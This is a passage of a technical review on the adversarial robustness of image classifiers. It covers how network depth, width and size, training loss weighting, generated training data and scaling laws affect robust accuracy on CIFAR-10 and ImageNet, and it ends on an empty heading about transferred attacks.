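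Huang, Wang and colleagues then scaled the whole 10-10-4 design up and down. Robust accuracy rose from 50.9% with 1.07 million parameters to 54.1% with 4.27 million, 55.0% with 17 million and 55.4% with 68 million. Adding parameters without changing the shape still helped, but the last fourfold increase added less than half a percentage point.

### Does a larger network have to be steeper?

Their explanation is that width and depth raise a network's Lipschitz constant, or maximum steepness. For a network with ReLU units, this constant is at most the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. If a layer has hⱼ units, the layer before it has hⱼ₋₁, and the weights between them are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σⱼ, then the expected value of that factor is at most (√hⱼ₋₁ + √hⱼ) · σⱼ. Over n layers, this gives the bound

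L ≤ ∏ (√hⱼ₋₁ + √hⱼ) · σⱼ

With 100 units in every layer and σ = 0.1, each factor is 2, so ten layers give a bound of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. Making the layers four times as wide doubles each factor and raises the bound to 4¹⁰, or about a million. Keeping the original width and doubling the depth to twenty layers gives the same bound.

The example keeps σ fixed, which is a strong assumption because networks usually start training with weights whose size shrinks as 1/√h. At 400 units, σ would then be 0.05, each factor would again be 2, and width would make no difference to the bound. Trained weights also aren't independent, and an upper bound does not show how steep a network actually is. The bound doesn't explain why the last stage is special either, because halving the width of all layers in a stage reduces their factors by the same proportion in any stage.

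The measurements are better evidence. For each test image, the researchers used PGD to search for the highest ratio of the change in the network's scores to the largest change in any pixel, then averaged these ratios over the images. Shrinking the last stage lowered this average. Narrowing the first stage made that stage less sensitive to changes in its input, but not the network as a whole. Narrowing the second stage made the whole network less sensitive but did not improve its robust accuracy. Lowering the Lipschitz constant is therefore not enough, because narrowing also removes capacity the network needs to fit the attacked images. The researchers conjecture that the last stage affects the network's sensitivity most because it is closest to the output.

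### Accuracy and stability

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, had already linked width to steepness, but they proposed changing the training instead of the network. An image counts towards robust accuracy if the network classifies it correctly and no permitted perturbation changes the prediction. They measured the second condition separately as perturbation stability, which is the share of all images, including misclassified ones, for which the prediction stays the same under attack.

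The training loss has two corresponding parts:

loss on clean images + λ · (loss on attacked images − loss on clean images)

The first part of the formula trains the network to answer correctly, and the second trains it to keep its answers stable under attack. With λ = 1, the clean losses cancel and the formula becomes ordinary adversarial training. TRADES, a widely used variant, replaces the difference in brackets with a measure of how far the attack shifts the network's predicted probabilities. The original TRADES experiments used λ = 6. Researchers often tuned λ on a small network and kept the same value for larger ones.

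Wu and colleagues trained WideResNet-34 with TRADES on CIFAR-10 at three widths and several values of λ, repeating each run three times. The table compares results at λ = 6 with those at the λ that gave each width its highest robust accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Width factor | λ | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
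| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

At λ = 6, stability falls as width grows, and the widest network is slightly less robust than the middle one. When λ is tuned separately for each width, the widest network is the most robust. Stability is then almost identical at all three widths, at about 72%, and the wider networks are more robust because they classify more images correctly. Part of the apparent limit on useful width therefore came from reusing a value of λ that suited smaller networks.

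The evidence that extra width hurts at a fixed λ is weaker than it first appears. At λ = 6, width 5 leads width 10 by only 0.27 points, which is smaller than the standard deviation for the wider network. The lead also depends on the attack, since the widest network was ahead under all three of the other attacks that Wu and colleagues tested. Under a Carlini-Wagner attack, for example, it scored 54.0% against 53.1%.

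Stability also counts wrong answers that don't change. At λ = 6, the narrowest network gave a stable wrong answer on 21.5% of images and the widest on 13.1%, calculated as stability minus robust accuracy. An attack that pushes an image away from its true label generally doesn't need to change an answer that is already wrong. The accuracy ratio excludes these images, and it was slightly higher for the widest network (0.64) than for the narrowest (0.63). Under ordinary adversarial training with λ = 1, however, the ratio fell from 0.62 at width 1 to 0.59 at width 10, so the correct answers of wider networks were less stable in that case.

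Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why wider networks are less stable. They prove that in a fully connected network with H layers of m units, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most of order √(mH). Making the network ten times as wide raises this bound by a factor of about 3.2. But the proof holds only for perturbations smaller than a constant divided by H⁶ and by a power of log m. For 34 layers, H⁶ is about 1.5 billion, so the result does not cover attacks of realistic size. Wider WideResNets did have larger gradients when they measured them during training, which is consistent with the result.

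Searching for the best λ on a wide network is expensive, so they developed a method that adjusts it during training. They first tune λ on a narrow network and record ζ, the final ratio of its clean loss to its stability loss. While the wide network trains, they update λ after each batch:

λₜ = max( λₜ₋₁ + 0.1 · (ζ − clean loss / stability loss), 0 )

If the stability loss is too large, the ratio falls below ζ and λ rises. For the network of width 10, this led to λ = 16.43 and a robust accuracy of 56.46% in 50 GPU hours. A manual search gave about the same result in 192. Under AutoAttack, a network of this size trained with the method scored 54.7%, compared with 53.1% for the original TRADES network.

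### Three design rules from 2023

Three later papers report searches for the best balance between depth and width. For *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Huang, Lu and colleagues trained more than 1,200 networks, mostly to find a rule for CIFAR-10, and named the resulting designs RobustResNets. For *RobArch* (2023), Peng, Xu and colleagues trained over 150 networks on ImageNet. *Robust Principles* (2023), by much the same team, restates the balance as a range that applies to networks with any number of stages.

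| | RobustResNet | RobArch | Robust Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images used to find the rule | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| What stayed fixed | Computation, at 5 to 40 billion operations per image | Parameters, at about 26 million | Parameters, at about 26 million |
| Balance of depth and width | Total blocks to total width factors, 7 to 3 | Deepen until training collapses, then widen | Average filters per layer divided by blocks, 7.5 to 13.5 |
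| Blocks per stage | In the ratio 2 : 2 : 1 | 5-8-13-1, or a multiple | Flexible, with a small last stage |

Huang, Lu and colleagues first varied depth and width separately, with 343 depth settings and 512 width settings. They conclude that neither correlates substantially with robustness, although the rank correlation with robust accuracy is much higher for total depth (0.56) than for total width (0.22). Ignoring ties, these correlations imply that the deeper of two networks was more robust in about 78% of pairs, and the wider in about 61%. When they then traded depth against width at a fixed amount of computation, robust accuracy rose until the number of blocks was about 70% of the sum of blocks and width factors, then fell quickly.

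The measure in *Robust Principles* makes the designs comparable. For each stage except the last, it divides the number of filters in a 3 by 3 convolution by the number of blocks, and then it averages the results. ResNet-50, the usual starting point on ImageNet, has 64, 128 and 256 filters and 3, 4 and 6 blocks in its first three stages:

(64/3 + 128/4 + 256/6) / 3 = 32

Peng and colleagues found the range of 7.5 to 13.5 for the width-to-depth ratio by training randomly chosen networks and looking at the most robust tenth under each attack budget. Training became unstable when the ratio was near zero. WideResNets scaled by the 7-to-3 rule have ratios of about 11 to 12, so the two teams arrived at similar proportions even though they used different images and held different quantities fixed. The standard WideResNet-34-10 has a ratio of 48, which is far too wide for its depth by this measure.

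The rules also make the last stage small, but in different ways. The 2021 design narrows it and keeps all five blocks. RobArch gives it only one block, with more filters than any earlier stage. The RobustResNet rule reduces both depth and width, although Huang, Wang and colleagues had found that combining their best depth and width settings was no better than narrowing alone.

The larger disagreement is about the first two stages. The 2021 paper's largest network, WideResNet-34-R, has width factors of 20, 20 and 8 with only five blocks per stage. Its width-to-depth ratio is 96, far outside the range that *Robust Principles* recommends. The 2021 paper kept the total at 15 blocks when scaling up the network, so it did not test whether extra depth would have been a better use of the parameters.

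The best depth is less certain. Peng and colleagues searched for the RobArch design with a fast one-step training method and stopped adding depth when catastrophic overfitting began, so the limit they found may be partly due to that method. When they enlarged the network from 26 million to 46 million parameters, extra depth raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 39.9% to 42.1%, and extra width raised it to 41.4%. At the next step, to 104 million, a wider version reached 43.8%, compared with 43.1% and 42.9% for two deeper, narrower versions. Whether to add width or depth therefore depends on the network's existing shape.

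### How much of the gain comes from shape

The redesigned networks are clearly more accurate under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, the smallest RobArch network scores 44.1% and ResNet-50 scores 35.0%, although both have 26 million parameters. On CIFAR-10, Huang, Lu and colleagues trained all their networks with TRADES and averaged three runs. The rows below pair networks that need similar amounts of computation.

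| Operations per image | Standard WideResNet | AutoAttack | RobustResNet | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 billion | 36.5 million parameters | 51.66% | 19.2 million | 54.42% |
| About 10 billion | 66.5 million | 51.97% | 39.0 million | 55.49% |
| About 19 billion | 128 million | 52.63% | 75.9 million | 55.84% |
| About 39 billion | 267 million | 52.80% | 147 million | 56.29% |

The RobustResNets also have a new type of block, so shape is not the only difference. In the largest WideResNet, changing the block alone raised accuracy under a Carlini-Wagner attack from 54.5% to 57.8%, while the scaling rule alone added about two points. The RobArch and *Robust Principles* networks also change the first layer, replace ReLU with a smoother function, and add squeeze-and-excitation modules, which rescale each filter's output according to the image as a whole.

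*Robust Principles* measures the effect of shape on its own, with three training runs per design. Bringing ResNet-50's shape into the recommended range raised its accuracy under ten-step PGD from 30.6% to 33.9%, without significantly increasing the number of parameters. All the changes together raised it to 39.7%, so shape accounts for a little over a third of the gain.

The two papers by Peng and colleagues appear to report ImageNet AutoAttack results for the same three networks under different names, because each network's parameter count, clean accuracy and robust accuracy match across the papers. These results therefore do not confirm each other. The CIFAR-10 results in *Robust Principles* are new evidence. They show that the full set of changes helped with every training method, but by very different amounts. For WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack accuracy rose by 3.5 points with ordinary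 adversarial training but only 0.3 with TRADES.

In its creators' tests on CIFAR-10, the 2021 design, WideResNet-34-R, beat a standard network of almost equal size (about 67 million parameters) by 0.6 to 1.6 points under AutoAttack across four training methods. Huang, Lu and colleagues independently repeated the comparison with TRADES and found a gain of 1.3 points. They also showed that WideResNet-34-R needs twice as much computation as the standard network, 19.1 billion operations against 9.6 billion. It leads the 128-million-parameter WideResNet in the table, which needs about as much computation, by only 0.6 points. A WideResNet with the 7-to-3 balance had 3.8 times fewer parameters than WideResNet-34-R and was about as robust.

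Despite these rules, some researchers still use the older design. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, tests a new defence on WideResNet-34-10. This makes the results easy to compare with earlier work, but a defence that helps a wide, shallow network with a large last stage may help a better-proportioned one less.

### When the smaller network wins

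Each row below compares a smaller network with a much larger one after the same kind of training. "Redesigned" means the smaller network has the changes from *Robust Principles*.

| Images, training and test attack | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training, PGD | 10-10-4 design at half width, 4.3 million parameters: 54.1% | WideResNet-34-10, 46 million: 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training, AutoAttack | Redesigned WideResNet-28-10, 37 million: 52.0% | WideResNet-70-16, 267 million: 50.2% |
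| CIFAR-10, TRADES, AutoAttack | Smallest RobustResNet, 19 million: 54.4% | WideResNet-70-16, 267 million: 52.8% |
| ImageNet, PGD training, AutoAttack | Smallest RobArch, 26 million: 44.1% | WideResNet-50-2, 69 million: 38.1% |

In every row, the larger network has the standard proportions, with many of its parameters in a wide last stage. Only the first row isolates the effect of proportions, because the smaller networks in the other rows also have different blocks. However, the first row's test was PGD rather than AutoAttack, and the smaller network's clean accuracy is 84.3%, almost three points below the larger one's.

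A smaller network can also score higher than a larger one because the training settings suit it better, for example when both use a λ tuned on small networks. That advantage should shrink or disappear when the settings are tuned separately for each network.

Among networks with the same design and sensible proportions, the larger ones were more robust. The largest RobustResNet has 7.7 times as many parameters as the smallest and scored 1.9 points higher under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. In the RobArch family, quadrupling the parameters added 4.8 points on ImageNet. The effect of size on CIFAR-10 is small enough that a better design can outweigh a sevenfold difference in parameters.

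The benefit of the redesign may shrink with more training data. For WideResNet-70-16, the redesign in *Robust Principles* added 1.9 points of accuracy under AutoAttack when the network trained on CIFAR-10 alone, 1.3 points with a million extra generated images, and 0.4 points with 50 million. With a million generated images, the redesigned 37-million-parameter network scored 65.1% and the standard 267-million-parameter network scored 65.0%. With CIFAR-10 alone, the smaller network was 1.8 points ahead.

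## How robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with size, data and compute

How much a larger network helps depends on how much data it trains on, so a good estimate has to vary both. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They used more than 200 training runs to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and training data.

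They used eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they made more with image generators, mostly diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures. Each network trained on 5 million to 100 million generated images and almost always used each one only once. They measured image quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images that is 0 when those statistics match. Their seven generator settings gave FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65.

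Adversarial training makes each image expensive. Ordinary training on one image costs about as much as three forward passes through the network. With a ten-step attack and the TRADES loss, the cost is about 27 forward passes, of which the attack accounts for 21. For N parameters and D training images, the total number of arithmetic operations is

training compute ≈ 7,822 · N · D

The multiplier is large partly because a convolutional network reuses each weight at many positions in the image.

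### The fitted formula

The formula for the loss on attacked test images is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B′ / D^0.23 + E′

The first term is the loss due to limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss due to limited data. E′ is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Image quality enters through the last two terms:

B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28 and E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

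Worse images therefore raise the floor E′ and also leave less to gain from adding more of them.

L is the TRADES loss, which Bartoldson and colleagues converted to robust accuracy with a straight line:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

The line fits the measurements closely, with an R² of 0.98. Accuracy is measured under 40-step PGD, which usually gives a figure about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does.

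They fitted the main constants to networks trained on the best images and the two quality exponents to three other sets. The formula predicted the losses well for two held-out sets, whose FIDs were 14.26 and 1.76. It fitted poorly when they included the worst images. They also left out networks below 100 million parameters that had trained on more than 10 million good images, because the smallest networks did worse than predicted with that much data. Putting these runs back hardly changed the constants.

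### What doubling the parameters buys

For a network with 100 million parameters trained on 100 million images with an FID of 1.65, the formula's three terms are 0.080, 0.109 and 0.561. They add up to a loss of 0.750, which gives a robust accuracy of 69.5%. The table shows the formula's predictions when the network size or the number of images changes.

| Parameters | Images | Relative compute | Loss | Robust accuracy |
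|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 million | 1 | 0.750 | 69.5% |
| 200 million | 100 million | 2 | 0.738 | 70.4% |
| 100 million | 200 million | 2 | 0.734 | 70.7% |
| 200 million | 50 million | 1 | 0.757 | 69.0% |

Doubling the parameters multiplies the size term by 2^−0.24, or 0.85, which adds 0.9 points if the data stay the same. It also doubles the compute, so if compute is fixed, the larger network can train on only half as many images. The data term then grows by 17%, which subtracts 1.4 points, so the larger network ends up half a point worse.

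At fixed compute, the effect of trading data for size depends on the starting point. A network of 10 million parameters trained on a billion images uses the same compute as the one in the first row, but by the formula it would gain about 0.8 points from doubling its size and halving its data, because its size is the main limit. The 100-million-parameter network is already slightly too large for its data.

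With good images, the best way to use more compute is to increase model size and data at nearly the same rate. For ten times the compute, that means about 3.0 times the parameters and 3.3 times the images. Adding more of the worst images helps little, so for those a simpler fit gives 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the images.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found much slower growth. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 models, using WideResNets of 36 million to 266 million parameters, and fitted a power law to the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of compute. Their exponent was 0.01, so ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 1.023, raising 60% to 61.4%. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula gives about 3 points for a tenfold increase from the compute of the 2023 record. The two results are compatible, because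 Debenedetti and colleagues used at most a million generated images, and much of their extra compute went into more attack steps or more passes over the same data. They also found that model size mattered more once generated images were available.

### Smaller networks trained for longer

A smaller network can reach the same loss as a larger one by training on more images. Starting from the best balance of size and data, halving the network's size means training on about 2.3 times as many images to reach the same loss, according to the published constants. Each image takes half as much compute, so total training compute rises by about 14%, though Bartoldson and colleagues put the increase at roughly 10%. The smaller network also takes half as much compute to run. Below about a twentieth of the best size, no amount of data is enough, because the size term in the loss alone exceeds the size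 and data terms combined at the best balance.

By this standard, the earlier record holder was too large. It was a WideResNet-70-16 that Wang, Pang and colleagues trained in 2023 with 50 million generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network less than a third of its size. They then trained a much larger one on far more data.

| Network | Parameters | Training images, counting repeats | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
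|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 267 million | 100 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | about 340 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 500 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The network that Peng and colleagues redesigned in 2023 held the record at 71.07%. It is about the same size and also used 50 million generated images, so the same criticism probably applies.

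Training length only partly explains the smaller network's win. The smaller network also trained on more distinct images, some of them from better generators, and it is deeper and narrower. Its width-to-depth ratio is about 15 by the measure in *Robust Principles*, compared with 35 for the older network. The scaling law describes a network only by its parameter count, so it cannot distinguish the effect of size from the effect of shape.

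Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained two transformers on the same 50 million generated images, mixed with real ones. An epoch here is 50,000 images, the size of the real training set.

| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
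| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.94% |

The large model trains about 3.3 times more slowly on the same hardware, so training the small model for 6,000 epochs takes slightly less time than training the large one for 2,000. The small model is ahead by 0.35 points. This lead is narrow and comes from single runs, but it agrees with the scaling law, under which size and training length are almost interchangeable near the best balance. The last row shows that the large model was far from fully trained at 2,000 epochs.

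### The contribution of generated images

When published networks are compared, differences in training data can easily affect robustness more than differences in size. These results are from RobustBench, which includes several generations of the same two WideResNets.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (2020) | 267 million | None | 57.1% |
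| WideResNet-28-10 (2021) | 36 million | 100 million | 63.4% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2021) | 267 million | 100 million | 66.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2023) | 36 million | 20 million, newer generator | 67.3% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 267 million | 50 million, newer generator | 70.7% |

The larger network is ahead by about three points in each of the later two generations. But the small network of 2023 beats the large one of 2021, and the large network gained 13.6 points in three years at the same size. Training methods also improved over that period, so not all of the gain comes from the images. Wu, Song and colleagues isolated the effect of the images by training ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of real and generated images. Its accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9% with only real images and 73.8% when nine in ten were generated.

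It is less clear why generated images help so much. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to image quality, which their formula measures by FID. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, suspect that quality may not be the most important factor. They cite earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and they found that networks trained on generated images concentrate the information needed in fewer dimensions. If they are right, a lower FID would not necessarily bring the gain the formula predicts.

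### A predicted ceiling near 90%

With unlimited parameters and unlimited images, only the E′ term of the loss remains. For images of perfect quality, E′ is 0.48, which converts to a robust accuracy of 90%. The maximum robust accuracy is 84% with images from the best generator in the study and 76% with images from a generator with an FID of 6.79.

Progress towards the ceiling is slow. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take about 10³⁰ operations even with perfect images. 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of the time would need about 3,000 years to do this. The network would have around 3 trillion parameters by their formula.

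These numbers depend heavily on the form of the equation. The formula includes a constant floor on loss, so it always predicts a ceiling on accuracy. A second formula, which treats poor data differently, has a floor of 0.52 for perfect images and puts the ceiling at 87%. A simple power law fitted to the best loss at each level of compute has no floor. At 10²⁵ operations, about 7,000 times the compute of Bartoldson and colleagues' largest run, the three methods predict losses of 0.61, 0.63 and 0.50. They regard these losses as similar, but the corresponding accuracies are 80%, 79% and 88%.

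The conversion from loss to accuracy is another weak point. It uses a straight line that gives an accuracy of 126% at zero loss, so the true relationship must bend somewhere, and the line was fitted to networks whose accuracies reached only the low seventies. The formula is well supported for networks somewhat larger than those tested, but a ceiling of 90% rather than 85% or 95% is much less certain.

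### Attacked images that no longer show their class

Another reason to expect a ceiling is that robust accuracy is scored against the original labels, which may no longer be right if a small perturbation changes what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues checked for this in the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified each attacked image and later its clean version. GPT-4 classified only the attacked images.

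On average, the three people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and each did at least 21% worse than on the clean versions. In one example, the attack turned a horse into what looks like a dog. The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Most of the rest were too unclear to show any object.

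People's average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46% if they also correctly classified all 7,371 images on which the network withstood the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues treat the very close match with the predicted ceiling as support for both figures, but it may be partly luck, because the predicted ceiling varies so much with the formula. People also misclassified more than a tenth of the clean versions, which are only 32 by 32 pixels, so the attack did not cause all their errors.

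The invalid images limit robust accuracy more directly, because a classifier that got every valid image right and every invalid one wrong would score 92.7%. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Three raters from one team are too few to make these numbers precise. The attacks were also computed on one network, and another network would produce a different set of invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, so the share of invalid images may grow as networks become more robust.

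Still, a few clear cases are enough to show that 100% is the wrong target at this perturbation budget. If a permitted change can turn an image of a horse into an image of a dog, a network that still answers "horse" is wrong by any ordinary standard, but the benchmark counts it as right. However, the best network in the study still fell short of people, failing on 1,902 images that they could usually recognise.

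### Records in 2025 and 2026

The WideResNet-94-16 was still first on RobustBench as of April 2026, with 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it first. A variant called MeanSparse, which adds a step to the finished network to suppress small variations in its internal signals, scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%. RobustBench ranks it second because its accuracy fell to 73.10% under an attack that replaces the added step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. *VanillaBench* uses the 75.28% figure and lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

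The best result is from the long-trained ViT-L/2 of Wu, Song and colleagues, which isn't on the leaderboard. They give its AutoAttack accuracy as 74.97% in the text and 74.94% in their full results. Its accuracy ratio is 0.78, almost the same as the WideResNet's 0.79, so its lead comes from higher clean accuracy. Huang, Chen and Lin reached 72.03% in 2026 with the much smaller ViT-B/2. They also trained its internal features to resemble those of a diffusion model, which added 0.7 points without making the model larger.

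For the WideResNet-94-16, the scaling law predicts 73.6% under PGD, or about 72.6% under AutoAttack. The actual figure was about a point higher, possibly because one in eight of the training images was real. For a WideResNet with as many parameters and training images as ViT-L/2, the law predicts about 72% under AutoAttack. The transformer did almost three points better, with only 50 million distinct generated images. By the same law, a WideResNet would need roughly ten times the compute to gain that much. The change of architecture has raised the record above the predicted curve, but it is still far below any of the predicted ceilings.

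### Other datasets, norms and budgets

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their law to one dataset, one norm and one family of networks, and they say others should test it more broadly. Some evidence already exists from 2021, when Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues trained two sizes of WideResNet with a million generated images for several benchmarks. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ figures below are from RobustBench, and the others are from Wu, Song and colleagues.

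| Test | WideResNet-28-10 (36 million) | WideResNet-70-16 (267 million) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 60.7% | 64.2% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 78.7% | 80.4% | 1.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 32.1% | 34.6% | 2.6 points |

The larger network is more robust in all three tests. In the first test, the scaling law predicts a gain of 2.9 points, which is close to the measured gain, given that these networks saw the same images many times. The gain is only half as large under the ℓ2 norm, so the law's constants do not apply to that norm, even for the same images.

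CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of equally small photographs, is much further from being solved. The top entry on RobustBench, a WideResNet-70-16, has a robust accuracy of 42.67%, and Wu, Song and colleagues reached 44.07% with ViT-L/2. No one has published a comparable human study for this dataset, so we don't know how much of the remaining error comes from invalid images.

The ceiling also depends on the perturbation budget. The ViT-B/2 of Huang, Chen and Lin has a robust accuracy of 72.03% at 8/255 and 91.74% at 2/255, which is above the 90% ceiling predicted for 8/255. Smaller changes are less likely to turn one object into another, so a smaller budget should have a higher ceiling.

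## ImageNet results scored by both top-1 and top-5 accuracy

The CIFAR-10 scaling results all use top-1 accuracy, so only the ImageNet results can show whether the choice of score matters. Kurakin and colleagues wrote that their top-5 width curves generally had the same properties as the top-1 curves, but they published no numbers for either set. Their tables give both scores for other comparisons, as do several later papers.

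"The same properties" can mean that top-1 and top-5 accuracy match in direction (the larger network of a pair does better by both), in ranking (a whole list of networks comes out in the same order by both), or in magnitude (the larger network's lead is equally big by both).

### Two extra blocks, scored by top-5

Kurakin and colleagues came closest to a size experiment with published numbers when they added two blocks to Inception v3. The table gives top-5 accuracy under the one-step "step l.l." attack, with the top-5 accuracy ratio in brackets.

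| Network | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, standard | 94.0% | 60.0% (0.638) | 55.6% (0.591) | 55.1% (0.586) | 57.2% (0.609) |
| Undefended, deeper | 94.4% | 63.3% (0.671) | 58.9% (0.624) | 58.1% (0.615) | 59.5% (0.630) |
| Adversarially trained, standard | 93.8% | 91.7% (0.978) | 91.9% (0.980) | 92.0% (0.981) | 91.4% (0.974) |
| Adversarially trained, deeper | 94.1% | 92.6% (0.984) | 92.7% (0.985) | 92.5% (0.983) | 91.6% (0.973) |

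Of the undefended networks, the deeper one is more accurate at every budget, by 2.1 to 2.8 percentage points in top-1 accuracy and 2.3 to 3.3 points in top-5. Its lead in accuracy ratio is almost the same for both scores. At ε = 4, the extra blocks raise the ratio from 0.347 to 0.381 for top-1 and from 0.591 to 0.624 for top-5. The top-5 figures have the same flaw as the top-1 figures, in that accuracy goes back up between ε = 8 and ε = 16.

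After adversarial training the leads are smaller, and some could be sampling error. For two networks with accuracies near p, each tested on n images, the 95% margin on the difference is about

1.96 · √( 2p(1 − p) / n )

With 50,000 images, the margin is 0.54 points when p is 75% and 0.34 points when p is 92%. It is somewhat too wide here because it treats the two sets of test images as independent, but both networks classified the same images. At ε = 2, 4 and 8, the deeper network leads by 1.9, 1.7 and 1.1 points in top-1 accuracy and by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 points in top-5, all outside the margin. At ε = 16, it leads by 0.5 and 0.2 points, both inside the margin. The deeper network's ratio at ε = 16 is 0.0003 higher for top-1 and 0.001 lower for top-5, but rounding in the published percentages is enough to produce these opposite signs.

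Differences in training settings are a bigger concern than sampling error. Kurakin and colleagues adversarially trained another network of standard depth with half the learning rate, and its top-5 accuracy at ε = 8 was 91.0%, compared with 92.0% for the one in the table. That one-point difference is twice the half-point gain from the two extra blocks.

### A reversal under basic iter.

Top-1 and top-5 accuracy diverge more under the multi-step attacks. On clean images, top-5 accuracy was 94.1% for the undefended network and 93.9% for the adversarially trained one.

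| Attack | Network | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iter. l.l. | Undefended | 49.3% (0.52) | 18.8% (0.20) | 7.8% (0.08) | 4.4% (0.05) |
| Iter. l.l. | Adversarially trained | 56.9% (0.61) | 21.3% (0.23) | 9.4% (0.10) | 5.5% (0.06) |
| Basic iter. | Undefended | 43.1% (0.46) | 34.8% (0.37) | 30.2% (0.32) | 28.8% (0.31) |
| Basic iter. | Adversarially trained | 44.3% (0.47) | 33.6% (0.36) | 28.4% (0.30) | 26.8% (0.29) |

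Under basic iter. at ε = 2, the undefended network has the higher top-1 accuracy (31.4% against 30.0%), but the adversarially trained network has the higher top-5 accuracy (44.3% against 43.1%). The ratios reverse in the same way. Both gaps are about twice the margin for sampling error, so the difference between these two networks is real. A difference between the two kinds of training is less certain, because a second adversarially trained network, apparently with the same settings, scored 28.4% by top-1 at this budget, 1.6 points below the first. Its top-5 accuracy is unpublished, but a similar drop would remove the top-5 lead.

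The choice of score also changes which attack is stronger. At ε = 2, the undefended network has lower top-1 accuracy under iter. l.l. than under basic iter. (23.3% against 31.4%) but higher top-5 accuracy (49.3% against 43.1%). The adversarially trained network shows the same pattern. This makes sense because iter. l.l. raises the score of one unlikely class, which in two or three small steps can push the true label out of first place without moving it far down the ranking.

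Robust accuracy is meant to measure performance under the worst permitted change, so the lower of the two figures is the better estimate for each score. At ε = 2, the adversarially trained network's lower figures are 29.1% for top-1 and 44.3% for top-5, compared with 23.3% and 43.1% for the undefended network. The adversarially trained network therefore scores higher on both, as it does at the three larger budgets. The reversal came from using the same attack for both scores when a different attack was stronger for each.

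### When the top-5 ratio is the lower one

Top-5 accuracy can never be lower than top-1 accuracy, but the top-5 ratio can be lower than the top-1 ratio. This happens whenever

(top-5 robust accuracy / top-1 robust accuracy) < (top-5 clean accuracy / top-1 clean accuracy)

For the undefended network under the basic iterative method at ε = 16, the left side is 28.8/25.9 = 1.11 and the right side is 94.1/78.3 = 1.20. The left side is smaller, so the top-5 ratio (0.31) is lower than the top-1 ratio (0.33).

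On clean images, when this network's first guess is wrong, the true label is among its next four guesses 73% of the time. That share falls to about 39% under step l.l. at ε = 16 and to about 4% under either multi-step attack. Successful multi-step attacks therefore usually push the true label below fifth place, although neither is designed to do so.

Basic iter. fails on nearly all of the remaining 25.9% of images, and these failures count as correct by both scores. The top-1 and top-5 width curves for basic iter. at large budgets should therefore look alike whatever the effect of width, so their similarity is little evidence about robustness.

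### Transferred attacks

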